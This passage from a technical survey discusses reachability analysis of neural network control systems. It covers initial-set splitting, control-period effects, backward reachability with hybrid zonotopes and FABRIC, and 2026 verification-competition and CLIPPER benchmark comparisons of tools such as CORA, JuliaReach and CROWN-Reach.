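The published algorithm loses the link between the state and the new control input because the Taylor model for the inputs has its own variables. In the running example, the state is a and the input is −b ± 0.1, where b varies independently of a, so the next state lies within ±1.55. Step 4 is exact for the set of inputs, but that set does not record which state produced which input. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis* lists JuliaReach among the methods that combine function approximations of the plant and the controller, but for this link the algorithm behaves like a range method. The software's documentation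 on JuliaHub lists Taylor-model reconstruction as the default at this interface.

### The experiments

Despite this loss, JuliaReach was the first tool to analyze all seven problems of the 2021 competition. Schilling and colleagues discuss six of them and compare JuliaReach mainly with Sherlock, which fits a polynomial to the controller and so keeps the link between the controller's input and output.

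On the unicycle, trajectories reach the goal only at the last moment. Without splitting, JuliaReach proved that three of the four state variables end within the goal's limits, but its lower bound for the fourth, the vehicle's y coordinate, was slightly too low. Splitting the initial set into 24 boxes let it prove the fourth as well. The 24 enclosures soon overlapped, which suggests that the controller quickly steers different starting states to nearly the same path. Sherlock needed no splitting but took more than five times as long, because it had to repeat its analysis for each of the two control inputs. NNV ran out of memory.

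Sherlock did much better on TORA, where the zonotope enclosure of the network was coarse and JuliaReach had to split heavily. JuliaReach did better on the double pendulum and the airplane, which have two and six control inputs, and Sherlock's enclosures diverged on both. Schilling and colleagues had to change the controllers for four of the problems, including these two, because Sherlock also requires a ReLU in the output layer. The changed controllers violated the original specifications, so the comparison on these four problems covers only the reachable sets and the running times.

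JuliaReach's success suggests that losing the dependence between state and input is tolerable on these benchmarks. The benchmarks run for at most 50 control periods, and each period is often too short for the held input to change the state much.

### Splitting the initial set

A tool can recover much of the lost dependency by splitting the initial set into cells, analyzing each one separately and taking the union of the results. Every starting state lies in some cell, so the union contains every reachable state, and the system is proved safe if the analysis proves safety for every cell.

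Suppose the tool in the running example passes on only ranges but cuts [−1, 1] into N equal cells. A cell with center c has half-width 1/N. Its control inputs lie within 1/N + 0.1 of −c, so its next states lie within 1.5/N + 0.05 of 0.5c. The union of the next-state ranges from all cells extends to ±(0.55 + 1/N), which is ±1.55 for one cell, ±1.05 for two, ±0.65 for ten and ±0.56 for 100. Splitting compensates for the missing link between states and inputs because each range of inputs now applies only to a small group of states.

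Smaller cells also leave fewer neurons undecided and reduce the error from linearizing the plant.

Splitting the initial set cannot remove errors that arise later. In the example, if the error stays at 0.1 however small the cells are, passing on ranges for ten periods widens the enclosure of even a single starting point to a half-width of 5.67. Sherlock's analysis of the double pendulum similarly diverged after seven control periods, even with each dimension cut into 30,000 pieces.

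The main obstacle to splitting is the number of cells. Cutting each of n dimensions into p pieces gives pⁿ cells, so halving every side produces 16 cells for four state variables and 4,096 for twelve. Covering the double pendulum's whole initial set at Sherlock's finest resolution would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ cells. MIT Communication Lab's *Annotated PhD Thesis Proposal* (2025) describes the method as effective except for this poor scaling.

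The cells are independent, so a tool can analyze them in parallel. CROWN-Reach does this on both GPUs and CPUs, while JuliaReach still processed its cells one after another in the 2026 competition. Independence also means that if some proofs fail, the tool can split only those cells further and keep the other proofs.

### Where to cut

Sasaki and colleagues list the splits the teams used in 2026. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle on its way to a goal. The benchmark has two controllers, a standard one and a "robust" one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

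| Benchmark | Tool | Pieces per dimension | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 | 1,024 |
| Navigation, standard controller | CROWN-Reach | 40 × 16 × 1 × 1 | 640 |
| Navigation, robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 1 × 1 | 25 |
| Navigation, robust controller | immrax | 15 × 15 × 1 × 1 | 225 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 | 240 |
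| TORA, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 4 × 3 × 1 × 1 | 12 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 | 72 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 | 225 |
| Unicycle | JuliaReach | 3 × 1 × 7 × 1 | 21 |

The teams kept the number of cells manageable by splitting only some of the dimensions. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, but six of them start at exactly zero, and CROWN-Reach split only four of the others. Splitting all six uncertain dimensions into eight pieces each would have produced 262,144 cells.

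The best dimension to cut is not always the widest one or the one in which the proof fails. On the unicycle, the unsplit analysis failed only on the y coordinate, yet the JuliaReach team cut the x coordinate and the heading instead. The heading starts in an interval only 0.01 radians wide, but it determines how fast y changes. The rule from the previous section, which multiplies each side's width by its coefficient in a linear bound, accounts for such effects. On the double pendulum, the JuliaReach team mainly cut the angular velocities and the CROWN-Reach team mainly cut the angles, so the best choice may also depend on the tool.

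Cells can differ in size. For the single pendulum, the script in JuliaReach's *Inverted Pendulum* splits the range of initial angles (1 to 1.175) at 1.1 and 1.16, and the range of initial angular velocities (0 to 0.2) at 0.09, 0.145 and 0.18. This gives 12 cells, which get smaller toward the corner with the largest angle and velocity. The angle has to fall below 1 within half a second, and the states near this corner have the least margin. A uniform grid with cells the size of the smallest one would need 120 cells.

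The amount of splitting also depends on the controller. CROWN-Reach needed 640 cells for the standard navigation controller and 25 for the robust one, and CORA had to split recursively only for the standard one.

### Why short control periods hurt

Each time the controller updates, it exchanges sets with the plant, which can add error. More frequent updates can therefore make verification less precise, even though engineers usually expect them to improve control. Schilling and colleagues say their method is limited mainly by the number of control periods and the sizes of the plant and the network.

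Some of these errors shrink as the control period gets shorter, and others do not. Suppose the plant in the running example is ẋ = 0.5u, so that one update per unit of time gives the same step as before. With more updates, each input acts for a shorter time. The table shows the half-width of the enclosure after one unit of time, with and without a fixed error of 0.01 at every update.

| Updates | Range only | Range only, plus 0.01 per update | Linear function | Linear function, plus 0.01 per update |
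|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.71 | 3.00 | 0.65 | 1.43 |

Losing the link between state and input adds little error when the controller updates frequently, because each input acts for less time. Fixed errors accumulate with every update, even when the tool passes on a function. Enclosing a tilted or curved set in a box adds such an error, because the size of the error depends on the set's shape and not on how far the plant has moved.

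The problem is most extreme in methods that cover the whole state space with a grid. After every period, they replace the computed set with all the grid cells it touches. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) studied an emergency-braking system with a generative network in place of the camera. Its grid had 100 × 100 cells, each covering 0.6 meters of distance and 0.3 meters per second of speed. At the original rate of 20 updates per second, a car in the slowest row moves at most 1.5 centimeters per period. Its enclosure still touches the next cell and expands to fill it, so after 99 periods, or about five seconds, the enclosure has crossed all 60 meters to the obstacle, although the car could have moved at most 1.5 meters.

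When Cai and colleagues returned to the grid after every period, they could not prove any cell safe. They proved 384 of the 10,000 cells safe by analyzing two periods together before returning to the grid, and 2,669 by analyzing three. Simulations found 3,463 cells unsafe, and the remaining 38.7% are the undecided regions on which CLIPPER was later tested. Reducing the controller's rate to 10 updates per second left 7.4% of cells undecided, and reducing it to 5 left 3.5%. The slower controllers performed slightly worse, with 1.7% and 4.4% more unsafe cells in simulation.

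Cai and colleagues also measured the effect of losing the link between state and input, using an aircraft that steers along a taxiway from camera images. From one starting grid cell, the analysis gave 18 possible cells after one period when it passed on only the range of steering commands, and 13 when it kept the link with star sets. After two periods, the counts were 55 and 40, and analyzing both periods together reduced the 40 to 25.

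ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, varied the update rate of the same taxiing system. They could show that the aircraft stays on the runway from 90% of the cells at one update per second, 89% at two, 76% at ten and none at 100. They then treated the controller as acting continuously, with no separate updates, and replaced it in each cell with a linear function plus an error interval. With this method, the share was 84%. But they had estimated the error intervals from samples, and neural network verifiers could neither confirm nor refute them for about 80% of the cells. In a few other cells, the verifiers found outputs outside the intervals. Widening all the intervals by 10% lowered the share only to 83%, but the wider intervals are not fully proved either.

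The competition's cart-pole benchmark runs for 10 seconds with a control period of 0.02 seconds, so the controller updates 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency may be why most tools failed on it. Only CORA verified it, and only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each of the four dimensions, or less than 3% of its volume.

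## Computing backwards from a target or unsafe set

The methods so far start from the initial set and work forward in time. Backward analysis starts from the unsafe set or the goal set and looks for the states that lead to it. For a discrete-time loop and a target set T, the backward reachable set for t steps is

Pₜ(T) = {x : the loop is in T exactly t steps after starting at x}.

The union of P₁ to P_K contains every state from which the loop enters T within K steps. If T is unsafe and neither T nor this union overlaps the initial set, the system is safe for K steps.

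In the running example, the closed loop halves the state at each step. If T = [0.5, 0.6], then P₁ = [1, 1.2] and P₂ = [2, 2.4]. Because a stable loop shrinks sets as it runs forward, computing backward enlarges both the sets and any error in their enclosures.

### Outer and inner sets

For an unsafe set, the tool must compute an enclosure of the whole backward reachable set, because a collision could start from any state left out. It must compute an inner approximation for a goal set, so that the result contains only states that are certain to reach the goal.

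If disturbances act on the plant, the two tasks also require different definitions. An outer set has to contain every state that reaches T under at least one possible disturbance, while an inner set can contain only states that reach T under all of them. Suppose the next state in the example is 0.5x plus an unknown disturbance of up to ±0.05. The states that may enter [0.5, 0.6] then form the interval [0.9, 1.3], but only x = 1.1 is certain to enter it.

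### Why the network cannot run in reverse

The plant is often simple to reverse, but the neural network controller cannot be inverted. If a linear plant has an invertible matrix A, the previous state is xₜ = A⁻¹(xₜ₊₁ − Buₜ). However, the control input uₜ depends on xₜ, which is unknown. A ReLU output of 0 could come from any input z ≤ 0, and many weight matrices are singular, so different inputs to a layer can give the same output.

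Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid inversion by running the usual forward analysis of the network on a region of candidate states and discarding those that cannot reach the target. For a linear plant, each backward step works as follows:

1. Ignore the network and allow every admissible control input. Linear programs find the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which some input leads into the target. These bounds form a box of candidates.
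2. Split the box into parts. On each part, use CROWN to bound the controller from above and below by linear functions.
3. For each part, minimize and maximize each state variable again, now allowing only inputs between the two linear functions.
4. Enclose the results in a box, which becomes the target for the next step back.

In the example with T = [0.5, 0.6], suppose the admissible inputs run from −2 to 2. Step 1 gives candidates from −0.5 to 1.6. On this interval both neurons are undecided, and one choice of CROWN's slopes gives

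−0.381 − 0.762x ≤ κ(x) ≤ 0.381 − 1.238x.

The next state can be at most 0.6 only if x ≤ 1.277, and at least 0.5 only if x ≥ 0.812, so the candidates shrink to [0.812, 1.277]. Because x is positive throughout this interval, both neurons are now decided, and bounding the controller again over it gives the exact answer, [1, 1.2].

*DRIP* (2022), by Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, builds on this repetition. It uses each enclosure as the domain for the next round of CROWN bounds and stores the enclosure as a polytope instead of a box. Each round adds faces that exclude more candidates.

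Rober and colleagues reduce the error mainly by splitting the candidate box into parts. They sample points from the box and draw a smaller box around those that reach the target. The final box must contain these samples, so tighter bounds inside the smaller box would not help. The algorithm therefore splits the part farthest from the smaller box, and stops splitting parts that cannot reach the target. To limit wrapping over several steps, the linear programs include the constraints for all steps up to the target.

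### Results of the linear-program method

On a double integrator, Rober and colleagues compared the area of the last enclosure with that of the smallest box around the true set. When each linear program covered only one step, the excess area was 24.5 times the area of the true box. Including all the steps in the linear program reduced the excess to 4.68 times, with no increase in running time (0.84 seconds). A version with a separate refinement pass reduced it to 2.97 times and took 1.43 seconds. Even very fine splitting leaves some error, because a trajectory can pass through the boxes for the intermediate steps without passing through the true sets.

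Backward analysis had a clearer advantage for a ground robot that has to pass an obstacle. The robot starts directly to the left of the obstacle, and its controller steers it above or below depending on its exact position. Backward analysis proved the robot safe in 2.0 seconds, while ReachLP, the forward method based on CROWN, took 0.5 seconds but could not prove safety. Because the network is continuous, the true forward set stays in one piece and bends around the obstacle. A convex enclosure of that set therefore covers the obstacle too. The backward sets stay close to the obstacle because the controller steers away from it.

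This advantage is over forward methods that use a single convex set. Exact star sets can represent a bent set as several pieces.

For nonlinear plants, the group replaces the dynamics with OVERT's piecewise linear bounds and solves mixed-integer programs. They tested this on a version of the robot whose network outputs a speed and a heading between 0 and 2π. The method proved safety for nine steps, but the backward sets extended unexpectedly far to the right of the obstacle. There, the network should output a heading near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it, both of which mean "right". Because the network is continuous, its output has to pass through π in between, which sends the robot left into the obstacle. The proof still held because the initial set was on the other side of the obstacle, and forward analysis from that set would not have revealed the fault.

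The largest test was a linearized quadrotor with six state variables. Splitting every dimension into five gave 15,625 parts, and the computation took 3,796 seconds. Faster handling of the linear programs, including skipping unnecessary ones, reduced this to 1,365 seconds, and guided splitting into 750 parts reduced it to 28 seconds. The first backward set also lay entirely inside the unsafe set, so no state outside the unsafe set can enter it in one step. This proves that trajectories starting outside the unsafe set stay outside it for any number of steps.

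### Hybrid zonotopes

Boxes and polytopes are convex, but the exact backward set of a ReLU loop may be bent or consist of separate pieces. Hybrid zonotopes can represent such sets exactly. They extend constrained zonotopes with binary factors:

Z = {c + Gξ + Hδ : −1 ≤ ξⱼ ≤ 1, δⱼ is −1 or 1, and Fξ + Eδ = b}.

Each choice of values for the binary factors δ gives a constrained zonotope, so a set with m binary factors is a union of up to 2ᵐ constrained zonotopes.

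The graph of ReLU on [−1, 2] needs one binary factor δ and four continuous ones:

z = 1 − 0.5ξ₁ − ξ₂ − 0.5δ and y = 1 − ξ₂, where ξ₁ + ξ₃ + δ = 1 and ξ₂ + ξ₄ − δ = 1.

If δ = 1, the second equation forces ξ₂ = 1, so y = 0 and z ranges over [−1, 0]. If δ = −1, the first equation forces ξ₁ = 1, so y = z, with both ranging over [0, 2].

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, connect these graphs layer by layer and obtain one hybrid zonotope that contains exactly the pairs (x, κ(x)). For a linear plant, the backward step then becomes an intersection:

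P₁(T) = {x : (x, u) is in the graph and Ax + Bu is in T}.

The tool adds equations that set Ax + Bu equal to a point in T, then drops the coordinates for u. This requires no inversion or approximation. The resulting set can serve as the target for the next step.

In this version, a controller with N neurons adds 6N continuous factors, N binary factors and at least 5N equations per step. The description therefore grows linearly with the number of steps and neurons, whereas it grew exponentially with the number of neurons in the group's earlier forward method (Zhang and Xu, 2022, *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*). The number of pieces can still grow exponentially, but many combinations of binary factors contradict the equations. For a 12-neuron network that models a pendulum, the five-step set had 60 binary factors, but only 31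 combinations satisfied the equations.

Zhang and colleagues computed 50 backward sets for this pendulum in 0.89 seconds, while an earlier exact method took 69.8 seconds. But building a hybrid zonotope mostly means assembling matrices, and checking whether it overlaps another set is harder because it requires solving a mixed-integer program. On a double integrator with 15 hidden neurons, building five sets took 0.007 seconds and checking them took 0.56 seconds. The check proved safety, whereas two of Rober's linear-program methods raised a false alarm.

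*Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023), from the same group, extends the method to nonlinear plants and to sigmoid and tanh controllers. Hybrid zonotopes have flat faces, so they can enclose these curved functions but not represent them exactly, and the backward sets are no longer exact. The algorithm tightens these sets by recomputing the plant's enclosure over a box around the previous result, much as *DRIP* does for the controller.

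### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network has a hidden state that carries information from one time step to the next, so its output also depends on earlier inputs. One way to analyze it is to unroll it into a feedforward network with a copy of every layer for each time step. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) instead computes a hybrid zonotope of pairs (x₁, xₜ), where x₁ is an initial state and xₜ is the corresponding state at step t. Restricting x₁ to the initial set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting xₜ to a target set gives the backward reachable set.

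Here, only undecided neurons add to the description, and each adds four continuous factors, one binary factor and three equations. Users can limit the number of binary factors, in which case the tool represents the neurons with the largest ReLU triangles exactly and replaces the others with their triangles, which gives an over-approximation.

In the main example, one recurrent network models two connected carts and another controls them. The two networks have only 12 memory units in total, and nine binary factors were enough for exact sets up to the fifth step. The example gives little evidence of how the method would perform on larger networks.

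Zhang and Xu recommend forward analysis for most safety checks, because the initial set is usually much smaller than the region that backward analysis has to search. But if a check fails, the backward set contains every initial state that leads to the violation. Engineers can run the loop from these states to obtain all the unsafe sequences.

### FABRIC

Backward analysis can also replace only the last part of a forward analysis. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) divides the time horizon into forward steps from the initial set and backward steps from the goal or unsafe set. Proving that the system reaches the goal requires the last forward enclosure to lie inside an inner backward set of the goal. Proving safety requires every forward enclosure to avoid the unsafe set, and the last one to also avoid the outer backward sets for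 all the remaining steps.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), a short paper by the same group, had outlined this strategy without test results. It defined the backward set only as the states that must reach the target. FABRIC also defines the set of states that may reach it, which safety proofs need when there are disturbances.

FABRIC computes outer sets by enclosing the plant with OvertPoly and repeatedly shrinking the domain. It does not need limits on the control inputs. The table below compares it with Rober and colleagues' mixed-integer method over five backward steps, using the medium-sized controllers.

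| Plant | Rober's method: time (s), volume | FABRIC, no shrinking: time (s), volume | FABRIC, with shrinking: time (s), volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1, 0.139 | 2.6, 0.157 | 5.2, 0.041 |
| Unicycle | 4,981, 1,700 | 55, 151 | 125, 42 |
| Attitude control | 1,903, 373,000 | 91, 25,700 | 1,060, 125 |

On attitude control, the volume of the box fell by a factor of almost 3,000. Because the box has six dimensions, its sides became about 3.8 times shorter on average. Rober's method often hit the time limit, which loosened its bounds, and it had to use a coarser model of the plant on this problem.

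To find an inner set, FABRIC searches for a box inside the outer set whose forward enclosure lies within the goal. The most successful variant samples the outer set, fits a large box within the convex hull of the samples that reach the goal, and checks the box with forward analysis. The guarantee comes from this final check, since the samples are only used to choose a candidate. An earlier tool, BURNS, found larger inner sets on TORA but no usable ones on the other two plants. This FABRIC variant succeeded on all three but took about an hour and a half on attitude control.

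Akinwande and colleagues then compared the combined strategy with forward analysis alone. They used 15 forward and five backward steps for TORA, 47 and three for the unicycle, and eight and two for attitude control.

| Plant and controller | Forward only, both properties (s) | FABRIC, goal (s) | FABRIC, safety (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, medium | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
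| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control, medium | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |

A single forward run checks both properties, so its time should be compared with the sum of FABRIC's two times. By this measure, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast on the unicycle, but took nearly twice as long on attitude control with the medium controller and more than seven times as long on TORA. The two unicycle runs took almost the same time, which suggests that most of it was spent on the 47 forward steps. Computing these steps only once could save more time.

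Some of the improvement on the unicycle may not come from backward analysis. FABRIC's forward part used mixed-integer programs covering up to ten steps, but the last one covered only seven. Forward analysis alone might also run faster with a shorter final program, but lose some precision. Akinwande and colleagues chose the division between forward and backward steps by hand and plan to automate it.

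## How tight and how fast the tools are

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce one of the tools they compare. In the annual competition, each team submits its own tool with its own settings, and all the tools run on the same server. This removes some sources of bias, but the published times still aren't a ranking.

### Measuring tightness

The simplest measure of tightness is the width of the enclosure in one variable, such as the quadrotor's final altitude. Users can compare this width with a limit in the specification, but it doesn't show how the variables constrain each other. For example, the rotated square from the first section has the same width in each coordinate as the box around it, but only half the area.

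Volume captures that difference but magnifies small errors when there are many variables. If one enclosure is 10% wider than another in every direction, its volume is 1.2 times as large with two variables and 3.1 times as large with 12.

The competition tests only whether the enclosure is tight enough to prove the property. This is usually what engineers need to know, but the result depends on how much margin the benchmark leaves. In the cruise-control benchmark, the gap between the cars starts at least 27 meters above the required minimum, so even a loose enclosure can prove the property. In the unicycle benchmark, the vehicle reaches its goal only at the last moment, so small errors can prevent a proof.

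Teams also choose settings that are just precise enough for a proof, so their times measure how long that proof takes. Wang and colleagues instead tried to tune the tools to produce similar enclosures before comparing their times.

### Why running times mislead

A tool's speed can depend heavily on its implementation. JuliaReach's developers rewrote the Taylor-model libraries after changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach's time on TORA with the ReLU controller fell from 232 to 66 seconds, and its time on a double pendulum fell from 40 to 14 minutes. The server, main settings and number of cells were the same in both years.

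How a run is timed can matter even more. On TORA with a sigmoid controller, JuliaReach took 19.5 seconds in Wang and colleagues' measurements but 0.15 seconds in the 2026 competition's report on nearly the same problem. Wang and colleagues timed the first run, while JuliaReach by default times a second run after a warm-up.

Differences in parallelism also distort the comparison. JuliaReach analyzes the 240 cells of the ReLU version of TORA one after another, taking about 0.27 seconds per cell. The server has 64 processor cores, so an ideal parallel version would take just over one second. CROWN-Reach, which already runs in parallel, took 2.9 seconds. The server's published specification lists no graphics processor, although CROWN-Reach and immrax can both use one.

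Sasaki and colleagues also advise readers to take the programming languages into account. CORA runs in MATLAB, while immrax uses JAX, a library that compiles numerical code before running it. The times also exclude the work of finding good settings. For example, JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 10⁻⁹ on the pendulums to 0.5 on a spacecraft problem.

CORA's time on the airplane benchmark rose from 2.7 to 6.8 seconds between the two years with no obvious cause, so a twofold or threefold difference between tools means little.

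### The 2026 competition

The following six plants cover most of the difficulties in the competition:

- **Cruise control** has six state variables and a controller with 100 ReLU neurons, which must keep a safe gap for five seconds.
- **TORA**, the cart on a spring, has four state variables. A controller with 300 ReLU neurons must keep all of them within ±2 for 20 seconds. A controller with 60 sigmoid neurons must bring the cart's position and speed into a target region within five seconds.
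- **The unicycle** has four state variables and 500 ReLU neurons in one layer. It must reach a small region around the origin with the right heading and speed.
- **The double pendulum** consists of two linked rods with a motor at each joint. Its "less robust" controller must keep both angles and both angular velocities between −1.7 and 2 for one second.
- **The quadrotor** has 12 state variables and 192 sigmoid neurons, and must reach the right altitude within five seconds.
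- **The navigation robot** has four state variables and 128 ReLU neurons. It must avoid an obstacle and be at its goal after six seconds.

The table shows the time in seconds for each proof. A dash means that the report gives no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TORA, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
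| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Double pendulum, less robust | Unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard | 412 | 135 | Not proved | – |
| Navigation, robust | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |

The immrax column is not directly comparable, because immrax assumes that the controller acts continuously.

CROWN-Reach is the only tool that proved every property in the table, but it took nearly an hour on the quadrotor, where it had to split the initial set into more than a thousand cells. CORA was about 100 times as fast. A likely reason is that errors can partly cancel in CORA's polynomial zonotopes, but not in the remainders of CROWN-Reach's Taylor models.

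JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's property only for an initial set one hundredth as wide as the full set in each of the six uncertain dimensions. Covering the full set would take 10¹² cells of that size.

The pattern reverses on the double pendulum, where CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds while the other two tools succeeded by splitting the initial set. CORA's run was short, so it might also succeed with more splitting.

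Some specifications are false, and the tools usually show this quickly. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found violations for the airplane and for the "more robust" double pendulum controller, in at most seven seconds each. That controller must meet tighter limits of ±1.5, and it fails from the corner of the initial set where all four variables equal 1.3.

In another benchmark, VerticalCAS, nine small networks issue climb or descend advisories to a pilot, who can respond with different accelerations. The aircraft must avoid a near-collision at each of the next ten one-second steps, whatever the pilot chooses. The CORA and CROWN-Reach tests used a simpler version, in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Both tools proved three of the eight resulting cases safe and the other five unsafe, each in less than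 half a second.

Three of the four initial descent rates are unsafe, because a violation under either assumption also violates the full specification. The slowest descent rate passed under both assumptions, but this does not cover a pilot who mixes the choices.

### Docking and cart-pole

No tool has solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, in which a network with 512 tanh neurons controls a spacecraft as it approaches another. For 40 seconds, the approaching craft's speed must stay below 0.2 plus 0.00205 times its distance from the other craft. CORA and JuliaReach both returned "unknown".

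Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear specification, the only one of its kind in the competition. But the initial set also leaves almost no margin. At the closest starting position, the speed limit is 0.403 and the highest starting speed is 0.396, so overestimating the speed by 2% makes the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded when its team halved the range of starting velocities, which lowered the highest speed to 0.198.

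Wang and colleagues used a version with the same kind of speed limit, a smaller range of starting positions and a single starting velocity. The margin in that version was about 0.075, and CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR-Express all proved the property in less than a minute, so the nonlinear limit alone does not prevent a proof. In the competition, CORA's enclosure also exploded during the run, which points to errors in the analysis of the loop.

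The cart-pole system must balance a pole, keeping position, angle and angular velocity within ±0.001 of their targets from the eighth to the tenth second. CORA proved this in 227 seconds, but only for the reduced initial set mentioned earlier.

GoTube, which took part in the competition in 2024, solves a new optimization problem for each point in time instead of starting from the previous enclosure, so errors don't accumulate over the many control periods. According to that year's competition report on neural controllers, this lets it handle systems such as the cart-pole. But its guarantee is statistical, so the enclosure contains all trajectories only with a confidence level that the user chooses.

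### The effect of training

The organizers included the navigation benchmark to measure how training affects verification. Its standard and robust controllers have the same architecture and differ only in whether they were trained on single states or sets of states.

CORA took 411.6 seconds for the standard controller, about 180 times as long as the 2.3 seconds it took for the robust one. CROWN-Reach was six times as fast on the robust controller as on the standard one, and JuliaReach and immrax verified only the robust one. These differences between controllers are much larger than most differences between tools, so engineers who can still retrain a controller may gain more from doing that than from switching tools.

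The set-based training probably helps because it penalizes controllers that turn a small set of states into a wide range of commands. The enclosure then grows less in each control period, and the tool needs fewer splits. But the benchmark contains only one controller of each kind, so it does not show how large the effect would be for other controllers.

### CLIPPER's comparison in discrete time

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on discrete-time versions of the 2025 benchmarks. They used the discrete-time modes of CORA and immrax, and modified CROWN-Reach, which has none. The table gives times in seconds. In the rows marked "no", the property is false in the discrete version, so a tool only had to compute the reachable sets.

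| Benchmark | Property holds? | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Yes | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | Failed |
| TORA, ReLU | Yes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | Failed |
| TORA, sigmoid | No | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 |
| TORA, tanh | No | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| Unicycle | Yes | 79.1 | 13.3 | Failed | Failed |
| Single pendulum | No | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Airplane | No | 14.6 | Failed | 61.1 | Failed |
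| Attitude control | Yes | 3.5 | Failed | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Quadrotor | Yes | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Docking | Yes | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Navigation, standard | Yes | 865 | 265 | Failed | Failed |
| Navigation, robust | Yes | 105.5 | 7.4 | Failed | Failed |

Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, CORA 8, immrax 7 and CROWN-Reach 4. The mixed-integer tools OvertPoly and OVERT also solved 4 each, but CLIPPER was 3.5 to about 1,000 times as fast on the problems they solved. CORA's final set had the smallest volume on 6 problems and CLIPPER's on 2.

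If only actual proofs count, CLIPPER's lead over CORA shrinks to six to five, and attitude control accounts for the difference. immrax has three proofs and CROWN-Reach has one.

CORA's advantage on the unicycle and the navigation robot comes from how the two tools represent sets. As these vehicles turn, the set of their possible positions turns too. CORA's zonotopes can rotate without error, but CLIPPER encloses each set in an upright box, which causes wrapping. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more often. On the standard navigation controller, this gave CLIPPER a smaller final set than CORA's, but CLIPPER took more than three times as long.

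Akinwande and colleagues attribute CLIPPER's advantage on the airplane and attitude control to the size of these systems, which have 12 and 6 state variables. The number of generators in CORA's sets grows with the size of the plant and the network, while CLIPPER stores only linear bounds.

The competition results weaken this explanation, though it remains plausible. In continuous time, CORA verified the attitude control benchmark in 5.2 seconds and the 12-state quadrotor in 33 seconds, whereas CLIPPER failed on the discrete quadrotor. CORA's failures in this test may therefore be partly due to its discrete-time mode or its settings.

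The test is also unlikely to represent CROWN-Reach fairly. The original tool proves cruise control in three seconds and both navigation problems in less than three minutes, but the modified version failed on all three. The modification replaces Flow*'s integration with Euler steps, which removes the Picard check that Flow* can use to tighten its remainders.

Akinwande and colleagues checked the other tools' settings against those used in the competition. They found that they had run CORA with one default configuration on every problem, which inflated its volumes but did not change any result, so they repeated those runs. On cruise control, they had to use shorter zonotopes than CORA's team does, because the team's setting crashed the discrete version.

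The paper gives a step of one second for TORA with the ReLU controller, which does not match the benchmark's result. With Euler steps of that length, the cart's position falls below −2 at the third step from every initial state, whatever the controller does, so the property would be false. The tools probably analyzed a version with a shorter step.

### Reading older comparisons

No current test includes all the tools. Verisig, POLAR and NNV were absent from both the 2026 competition and the CLIPPER comparison. POLAR competed in 2022, when Manzanas Lopez (2022) reported results for four tools on ten problems. CROWN-Reach joined in 2024 and immrax in 2025, so POLAR has not competed against either.

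NNV is the easiest to compare with the 2026 entrants because it took part in 2025, when the benchmarks and server were the same. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that it took 26.8 seconds on cruise control, 25.0 on TORA with the ReLU controller and 405 on the robust navigation controller. NNV was slower than the 2026 entrants on these benchmarks, except JuliaReach on TORA. It could not prove the properties for the unicycle, attitude control or quadrotor benchmarks.

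The best evidence on POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 is Wang and colleagues' comparison, in which POLAR-Express settled every problem. But benchmarks with the same name can differ. For example, their cruise-control problem has a tanh controller with 60 neurons and a plant with two more variables than the competition's version. JuliaReach returned "unknown" on their problem, although it proves the competition's version in half a second.

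Speed comparisons also become outdated. In Wang and colleagues' test, CORA ran for 2,297 seconds on the quadrotor and completed only 20 of the 50 control periods, while POLAR-Express proved the property in 529 seconds. CORA now proves a nearly identical problem in 33 seconds, so the old result is no longer evidence that POLAR-Express is faster. Because the computers differ, the new time does not establish that CORA is faster than the current POLAR-Express.

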